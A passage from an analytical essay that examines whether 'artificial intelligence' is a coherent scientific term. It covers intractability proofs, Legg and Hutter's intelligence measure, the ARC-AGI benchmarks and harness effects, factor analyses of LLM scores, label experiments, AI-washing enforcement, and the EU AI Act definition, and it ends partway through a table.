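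Two days later he partly retracted the argument. In *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he apologized for attacking a straw man and for implying that arguments about the name were a waste of time. He said there were many good arguments against the term, and that giving in to the "larger cultural momentum" was his personal decision. Chris Krycho made the opposite decision in *Naming Policy*, where he says he will write "large language models" because "AI" obscures far more than it illuminates.

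Neither writer offers evidence about which choice helps readers understand better. A reply to Willison, *Thoughts on “It’s OK to call it Artificial Intelligence”*, adds that meanings change, so what McCarthy meant in 1955 doesn't determine what the term should mean now. Established usage shows that people can communicate with a word, but they can do that with "sunrise" without learning any astronomy from it.

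### Reclaiming AI for the study of minds

Bender's concession that AI names a research field gives defenders of the term only limited support. Parapsychology also has journals and conferences, but they don't show that anyone can read minds. AI's search for general methods is a stronger reason to consider it a real subject. Bender accepts two versions of this aim, a system that works on new data and an algorithm that developers can train for different tasks. She objects to a third, the search for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do.

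Some critics of the industry want to keep the name for research that uses computers to understand people. Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues propose this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They quote Herbert Simon, who said in 1983 that AI had two goals: getting computers to do smart things so that people don't have to, and using computers to simulate people to find out how people work. They want to revive the second goal without "makeism", their name for the beliefs that we can build a mind on a computer and that doing so would explain it. Some makeists also think there is no other way to explain it.

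Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They want psychologists to use the mathematics of computation to test theories, not to build replicas of the mind. This work doesn't require a replica. For example, many procedures will sort a list, so watching someone sort cards correctly doesn't reveal which one the person uses. And if a theory of how people make decisions requires more steps than any brain could carry out, the theory needs revising.

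They reject makeism partly because they believe they have proved that learning to behave like a person from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast that no computer could manage it except in trivially small cases. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples of situations and human responses, and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program *A*, within a given size limit, that does slightly better than chance:

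Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *A*(*s*) is the program's response, *B* is the set of possible responses and *B*ₛ is the set of responses a person might give. If there are 1,000 possible responses and 10 of them are human-like, a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. The margin ε may shrink as the length *n* of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

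The proof connects this task to a known hard problem. Suppose you are given strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either a small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it several times on the labelled strings and test the resulting programs on new strings. A program that beat chance would show that the labels were predictable, and she would have solved Hirahara's problem quickly. So, according to the argument, no fast learning method exists.

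In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out a gap in the proof. The task is described as learning from examples of human behaviour, but the proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every such source, which researchers have known in general terms since the 1980s. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a great deal of structure, as when people's chess moves follow the rules of chess.

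Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would prove that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done this since 2012. It would also prove that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from light ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say they gave Dr. Ingenia an easier job than real engineers have, so the real job must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy answers that they also made her job harder, by requiring her method to work on sources that may look nothing like human behaviour. One could try to repair their argument by claiming that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose outputs nobody could learn to predict. But people need pen and paper for complicated algorithms, and learning may become easier if the training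 data include the intermediate steps.

Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands, and with it the claim that current systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn to behave like people. The objection doesn't affect the proposal to use computation as a tool for psychology, which never depended on the proof. Bender is unsure whether cognitive scientists can reclaim the term, given how much corporate marketing relies on claims to match or exceed human performance.

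### Whether any result depends on the word

The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't need the term "AI", though it seems a good candidate for a result that does, because they call Dr. Ingenia's task "AI-by-Learning". If we rename the task G0034, in the spirit of McDermott, every line of the proof still works, but the task no longer seems connected to minds. Guerzhoy also says the task in the formal proof is misnamed, since it is the general problem of learning a function from examples.

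The same is largely true of other theorems. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) surveys undecidability, limits on proof and the "no free lunch" theorems, under which no learning method is best on every possible problem. These are results about computation, logic and learning. The vocabulary does matter in an entry on the unpredictability of superhuman AI, and the survey includes the query "definition of superhuman?" beside it.

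Appleton writes in *Empty Pointers and Constellations of AI* that most people in the field rarely say "AI" and instead name a technique, such as reinforcement learning. Hawley reports that some researchers avoid the term because it is ambiguous.

Engineering standards use the term. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as, roughly, an engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This definition establishes what the related standards cover, though any other label with the same definition would work as well. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales arguably meets the definition, which contains nothing an engineer can test.

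"Machine learning", "search" and "planning" can't quite replace "artificial intelligence", because they name methods. Deep Blue relied on search and on chess knowledge programmed by people, while DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Someone comparing the two can call them chess programs, but comparing hand-written rules with learning across chess, translation and medical diagnosis requires a broader name for what the researchers were trying to do.

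The test is also strict enough to exclude "planet", since the law of gravitation applies to Pluto whatever astronomers call it, yet few people conclude that the word has no place in science. Siegel's claim that "AI" has no such place is therefore too strong. Siegel would be right to claim only that calling a system AI doesn't explain how it works, and that every known theorem about the system could be stated without the word.

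## Whether machine intelligence can be defined and measured

Siegel dismisses every verbal definition of AI, and Parnas wrote in 2017 that he had yet to hear a scientific one. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had already given a mathematical definition. Other researchers have since proposed definitions that come with practical tests, and the same system can do very well on one test and very badly on another.

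### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. Most describe someone who achieves goals in surroundings they don't fully know in advance, so Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They list similar definitions, including McCarthy's.

They then turned each part of that phrase into mathematics. An agent sends an action to its environment, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess. Most games, puzzles and jobs fit this pattern. The intelligence of an agent π is

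Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
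- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The set E is infinite, so the environments can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an IQ test is 10, and agents that expect simple patterns similarly score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

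The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue scores very low because it gets a lot of reward in one complicated environment, chess, and little anywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost everywhere.

### The choice of reference machine

Consider two agents and only three environments:

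| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward to A | Reward to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525. Agent B scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.45, so A is more intelligent.

But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that on another reference machine, environment 3 takes one bit to describe and environment 1 takes three. The agents behave as before and earn the same rewards, but A now scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.6375, so B counts as more intelligent.

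Mathematicians usually worry little about the choice of machine. Changing it alters the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the size of a program that translates between the two machines, and this hardly matters for long programs. But in this measure of intelligence, each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight, and environments with short programs dominate the total. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

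Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed and that gets the highest possible score under its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter built a second machine that puts nearly all the weight on one environment. If an agent opens with the same action as AIXI, this environment gives it no reward forever after, and if it opens with any other action, the environment gives it the maximum reward forever after. AIXI therefore scores close to zero under the second machine, while any agent that opens differently scores close to one. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any program, even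 one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it very nearly the highest possible score.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They call their machines unnatural, but researchers can't yet simply use a natural one, because nobody has worked out what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried rating each machine by how easily the others could simulate it, but the calculation had no stable solution. Researchers could instead require a short translation to some trusted machine, but they would then have to decide which machine to trust.

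I think "subjective" overstates the practical problem. A consumer price index also depends on the choice of a basket of goods, and economists find it useful because they publish the basket and keep it fairly steady. If every price rises, every basket shows inflation. Likewise, an agent that does better in every environment ranks higher under every reference machine. The choice of reference machine matters when each agent is better at different things, as A and B are.

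A more basic obstacle to using the formula is that no program can calculate K in general. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter reply that the best mathematical definition of randomness is also uncomputable, so statisticians check a sequence for many particular patterns and accept that they may miss one. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore tried to approximate the measure by testing agents on a sample of randomly generated programs. This works for simple learning programs, but a person has no obvious advantage in an environment produced by random code, and Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much better than some existing algorithms.

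*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but objects to Occam's razor itself. If an agent's actual surroundings are complicated, the formula gives most of its weight to environments the agent will never encounter.

So machine intelligence can be defined precisely, but Parnas would probably not have been satisfied, because he wanted a definition based on measurement.

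### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that researchers were measuring skill when they should have been measuring intelligence, which he defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people get the same mark in a Spanish exam, but one grew up in Madrid and the other started learning a month ago. Their skill is equal, but the second person's mark is much better evidence of an ability to learn. Developers can raise a system's skill by supplying more training data or building in more knowledge, so Chollet's definition discounts for both. It also takes account of how far the new tasks differ from those the system has practised and how wide a range of tasks the system covers.

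Legg and Hutter had refused to make efficiency part of their definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Their definition is closer to Chollet's than this suggests. The rat uses brain tissue efficiently, whereas Chollet cares mostly about efficient use of experience. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, because an agent misses rewards while it is learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

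Chollet's paper came with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

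It remained hard for AI systems for five years. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, gives the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through huge numbers of small hand-written operations. LLMs that answered immediately did poorly, whatever their size. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5%, using a network that adjusted itself to each puzzle's examples before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models then made rapid progress by reasoning at length before they answered. In March 2025 the foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on which people need about five minutes per puzzle. The best contest entry that year scored 24%.

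The percentage of puzzles a system solves doesn't fully measure what Chollet defined, because it leaves out how efficiently the system solves them. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), systems with similar accuracy on these puzzles differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand.

The foundation also came to suspect that companies' models had been trained on puzzles like ARC's. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning ("Green (3)"), although the foundation's prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data. The foundation says that this may have been incidental rather than deliberate. Either way, by Chollet's distinction,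 a model with such training may be showing skill rather than intelligence.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games. Players aren't told the rules or even the aim. They have to work out what counts as winning by trying things, and then win several levels of increasing difficulty. The 110 private games are designed to differ from the 25 public ones, to make practice less useful.

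The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number that a fairly good human player took:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1% for that level. A system that finished every level but took twice as many actions as the person would score only 25%, so a system can score low despite completing many levels. The best model at launch can't have had much success, however, because it averaged 0.50%, and completing only the easy first level of a five-level game as efficiently as the person earns 6.7% for that game.

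The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person might not be able to complete them all.

Scores then rose extraordinarily fast:

| System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at launch | Common prompt, no harness | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
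| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning effort set to none | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the ordinary software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long. OpenAI complained about this difference in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* in July 2026, before releasing Astra in September.

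OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% in its opening summary. News outlets compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement between two models from the same company.

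Whether the higher score is legitimate depends on what the harness contributes. Before launch, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the first result belonged to the researchers, just as much of the intelligence behind the penny-matching box belonged to Dupchak. The Provider Adapter, however, contains no strategies for these games. It lets the model retain its earlier reasoning, as human players did throughout. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the run at $19,000, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness. I would count the higher score as a real achievement of the whole system, though not as a measurement of the model alone.

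In its paper, the foundation counts a system as beating ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency on games it has never seen. Astra has effectively met this criterion, using fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Practice on similar games may have helped, as the foundation thinks it did with the earlier puzzles, but we can't tell from the scores.

They also can't show that Astra learns everything as efficiently as people do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's approach may define general intelligence so tightly around one class of puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for those puzzles. The foundation expects to keep making new tests as systems pass the old ones, which may recall Tesler's joke that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The difference is that the foundation publishes each test, with its scoring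 rule, before machines can pass it.

### A psychologists' checklist

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and many colleagues take a more traditional approach in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They identify those abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from decades of statistical work on people's test scores.

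Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from it and give each 10% of the total score. They are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks, the level of an educated adult, for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

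The profile is more useful than the total because it shows what is missing, and anyone who disagrees with a mark can look at the tests behind it. The total depends on the choice of abilities and on equal weights that nobody has derived, and an average can hide a crippling gap. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90% and still have what amounts to amnesia.

The theory behind the checklist is also a theory about people. Psychologists group two tasks under one ability when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and machines may not follow that pattern. Legg and Hutter raised this problem in 2007. IQ tests are based on the assumption that the person taking them has more than a set of tricks for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, but a machine could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

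*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the psychological definition and Chollet's also leave open whether a generally intelligent system must choose its own goals as well as perform well on set tasks.

### Whether intelligence is a single scale

All these totals place systems on a single scale, and Siegel thinks no such scale exists. He criticizes a chart that Nick Bostrom showed in a TED talk, which runs from a mouse through a chimp and a "village idiot" to the physicist Ed Witten, with an arrow for AI pointing the same way. Siegel accepts that one can rank networks by how many trucks they find in photographs. But he says that getting better at such tasks doesn't bring a machine closer to human common sense, which is a peculiar product of human brains rather than a stage every developing intelligence passes through.

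Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*. Howard Gardner later argued for several separate intelligences, including musical and interpersonal ones. A popular compromise puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialized abilities underneath.

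Researchers have now applied Spearman's method, factor analysis, to machines. They look for a few hidden quantities that would account for the correlations among many test scores. Ryan Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), analysed 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in the journal *Intelligence* (2024), analysed 591 LLMs on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Larger models tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, the kind of thing a school exam measures.

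Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in the field, assumes a single scale in order to combine results from many tests. Its Capabilities Index fits a curve of the form

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Because the formula gives each model only one number, the index can't by itself show that one number is enough. In a separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham checked for other dimensions. General capability accounted for most of the pattern. The next dimension separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and since Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it, he named it after them.

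These results count against part of Siegel's claim. He predicted that a system trained to recognize objects would get better only at recognizing objects, but LLMs have improved at many tasks at the same time.

Correlations between LLMs' scores on different tests don't show that LLMs have a single trait called intelligence. Rich countries tend to have both better hospitals and better orchestras because they have more money to spend on each, so a factor analysis of countries would find a general factor even though better orchestras don't improve hospitals. Similarly, a company with a bigger budget can use a larger network, more text, and more exercises in mathematics and programming. Scores in all these subjects would rise together even if the abilities inside the network were completely separate. Many of the models in a large sample are also modified copies of a few originals, so they share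 strengths and weaknesses.

Researchers could distinguish the explanations by holding the general training fixed and adding exercises in one subject. If a single trait is responsible, other subjects should improve too, even those with little obvious connection to the exercises. Correlations among competing companies' finished products can't show whether this happens.

A common factor among machines also doesn't put people on the same scale, because a factor analysis of LLMs compares LLMs only with one another. The tasks that separate strong LLMs from weak ones may differ from the tasks that separate people, and the gaps between LLMs and people can be bizarre. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it couldn't get past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game until OpenAI changed the harness.

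People often call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". The ARC Prize Foundation thinks the phrase is imprecise because the pattern has a cause. It says models reason well in subjects they have learned enough about and where a program can check their answers during training, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. If so, the unevenness should persist wherever checking is difficult or expensive, even as average performance rises.

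Siegel is therefore right that Bostrom's chart is a bad picture of current systems. But his objection matters less as systems improve. A machine that was better than people at nearly every intellectual task would rank above them under almost any reasonable weighting of those tasks, whether or not intelligence is one thing, just as every basket of goods shows inflation when every price goes up.

### What the tests measure

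A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and colleagues argued that tests of general ability lack it, because any test is a finite collection that particular people chose for particular reasons. They discuss ImageNet, which researchers had treated as a measure of progress towards vision in general, and GLUE, a set of language exercises that researchers had treated as a measure of progress towards general language understanding. The paper recommends testing specific abilities for specific purposes instead.

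This is a strong objection to reading "general intelligence" into a single score, and it applies even to ARC-AGI, which its designers built to avoid the weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. But finite tests can support general conclusions. A driving test covers a few streets on one afternoon, and it is useful because people who pass tend to drive acceptably elsewhere. Researchers can check an intelligence test by seeing whether it predicts performance on tasks its designers didn't choose.

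The ARC Prize Foundation claims some success of this kind. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 reflected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before programming agents built on them became widely useful. That is encouraging, but the designers picked out this one success afterwards. A better check would be to record models' scores now and let someone else choose next year's tasks.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that current LLMs are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard, including Turing's. In one experiment, judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues think critics demand too much, because general intelligence doesn't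 require perfection, mastery of every subject or a mind that works like ours, and no individual person could meet the first two conditions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, is among those who disagree. He argues that a system can give impressive answers by approximating patterns in its training data and still fail unpredictably when a problem departs from them. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch results, a few weeks after the *Nature* comment, seemed to support his argument. Systems that supposedly had human-level intelligence could barely start games that members of the public had finished, though this evidence was much weaker by September.

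A better reply to Chen and colleagues may be that GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. They excuse gaps in an LLM's abilities because people have gaps too, but someone who can't speak Mandarin can spend two years learning it and still know it the following year. An LLM's network normally stays fixed after release, so anything it learns on the job has to be kept in notes or a saved record. Astra's results suggest that such records can help a lot, because its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning. But people can finish most of the games in ARC-AGI-3 in a few minutes, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can build up a skill over months.

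## What the word does to readers, buyers and laws

Many critics care less about whether "artificial intelligence" is a scientific term than about how it affects people who hear it. LaCroix and colleagues think the field's vocabulary leads listeners to credit software with abilities it lacks. Experimenters can test this by describing the same system to different people in different words.

### Experiments that change only the word

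Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two such experiments with paid online participants, most of them British. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms with no further information, and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements concerned competence, for instance that the thing has great capabilities. Others credited it with a mind, including intentions, beliefs and free will. These are the average ratings for four of the terms:

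| Term | Competence | Has a mind | Complexity | People can control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 2.39 | 3.76 | 3.52 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 1.97 | 3.66 | 3.69 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 1.76 | 3.51 | 3.91 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 1.93 | 3.68 | 3.43 |

The critics are right that "artificial intelligence" makes people think of a mind more than "computer program" does, although its rating of 2.39 is still on the disagreeing side of the scale. But people didn't rate it as more competent than "computer program", and they gave "computer" the highest competence rating, 4.23.

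The same people also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. No term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence", and the estimated differences were all below 0.15 on a five-point scale. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as "not a human". Even so, if the term "artificial intelligence" made people seriously overrate machines, the effect should have appeared in these ratings.

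The second experiment, with 622 people, used a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version he works in a factory, and the system assigns him a machine component to check. In the other he works in a call centre, and the system evaluates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7:

| Who decides | Evaluating Chris | Assigning his work |
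|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |

When the task was evaluating a person, people trusted a system least if it was called "artificial intelligence". They trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more by nearly a full standard deviation, which is a large difference for a change of two or three words. When the task was assigning work, they trusted the statistical model least. The task affected trust more than the name did, and trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher for assigning work than for evaluating a person.

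These conditions are close to ideal for finding an effect, because participants knew little about the system except its name. Langer and colleagues expect the effect to shrink when people know more, for example that the system made accurate predictions in 95% of tests.

Recent experiments with more realistic material find smaller effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that flattered them. A basic label saying that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference, perhaps because people already knew. Labels that warned about flattery or its effects lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how readily people accepted its advice.

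*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author made no difference, though most readers believed the label.

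These two experiments vary what people know about a source, whereas Langer and colleagues varied what it was called, so the experiments aren't strict replications. A closer parallel is *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), a placebo study based on Fitts' law, which predicts how long people take to point at a target. As the title indicates, claiming that AI was involved raised expectations without improving results.

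### Buyers and investors

Calling a product "AI" can make people less willing to buy it, according to experiments with more than 1,000 American adults by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and two colleagues. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes one experiment in which two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the words was less likely to want the television. The words reduced interest in all eight categories of products and services that the team tested, and the effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services. Cicek attributes the effect to lower emotional trust.

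When a description includes "artificial intelligence", buyers may also infer something about the product, for instance that it makes decisions for them or that more can go wrong with it. Buyers who dislike that are responding to a feature as well as to the word. Cicek's participants were also reporting what they would buy, not what they had bought.

Lee's *When AI Disclosure Backfires* tracked the clicks and transactions of 152,634 people between November 2024 and August 2025. Shoppers saw summaries of customer reviews with an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label. The labels told shoppers who wrote the summary, so this study can't isolate the effect of the word "AI" either.

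Researchers who pooled experiments on AI labels estimate an average drop of about 0.21 standard deviations in consumers' responses, but individual results range from −2.43 to +1.66. The average is therefore a poor guide to how consumers will respond to any particular product.

Investors like the word, which gives companies another reason to use it. In 2019 the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups classified as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40% of them that AI was important to the product. It also reported that AI startups raised 15% to 50% more per funding round than other technology companies. Outside analysts had supplied many of the classifications, so the startups in that 40% were not all lying, but they had little reason to correct the mistake.

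### False claims

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false claims about using AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission announced its first two cases in March 2024, against the small investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia claimed from 2019 to 2023 to use machine learning on its clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but lacked the capabilities it claimed. It also found that Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

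Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website without human help, and raised more than $40 million. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with fraud, and the SEC sued him. The prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a call centre in the Philippines were filling in the orders by hand.

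The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced five AI cases together in September 2024. One was against DoNotPay, which agreed to pay $193,000. It had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing on general text, the tool was 53% accurate. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against the writing tool Rytr. The FTC had objected that Rytr's software could produce fake reviews, not that the company had lied about using AI.

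The authorities didn't need to define intelligence in these cases, because they could compare a specific claim, such as "no human help", with what the company was doing, such as using a room full of people to type. The cases also show that a claim to use AI can be false, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the term refers to nothing. But these were easy cases. It is much less clear whether a company has lied if it advertises "AI-driven forecasts" and runs a simple regression, which fits a line to past data.

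### The European definition

Siegel tells lawmakers not to regulate "AI". He is willing to see them regulate biased decisions by algorithms and autonomous weapons, but thinks the term is too imprecise to use in a law. The European Union did use it. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, closely follows a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, which describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) breaks the Act's version, Article 3(1), into seven elements:

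1. The system runs on machines.
2. Its designers intend it to operate with some degree of autonomy.
3. It may adapt after release.
4. It has objectives, whether explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. The outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

Most of these exclude almost nothing. A program is autonomous enough even if someone types in the input, as long as the program works out the answer. The word "may" makes adaptation optional. That leaves inference to separate AI from other software, and the Commission calls it the indispensable condition. Inference covers machine learning and systems that reason from knowledge written down by experts, but not software that only executes rules written entirely by people.

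The Commission approved a draft of the guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them that July. Applied to four familiar programs, they give these results:

| Program | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regression in an ordinary spreadsheet | No | Well-established method that amounts to "basic data processing" |
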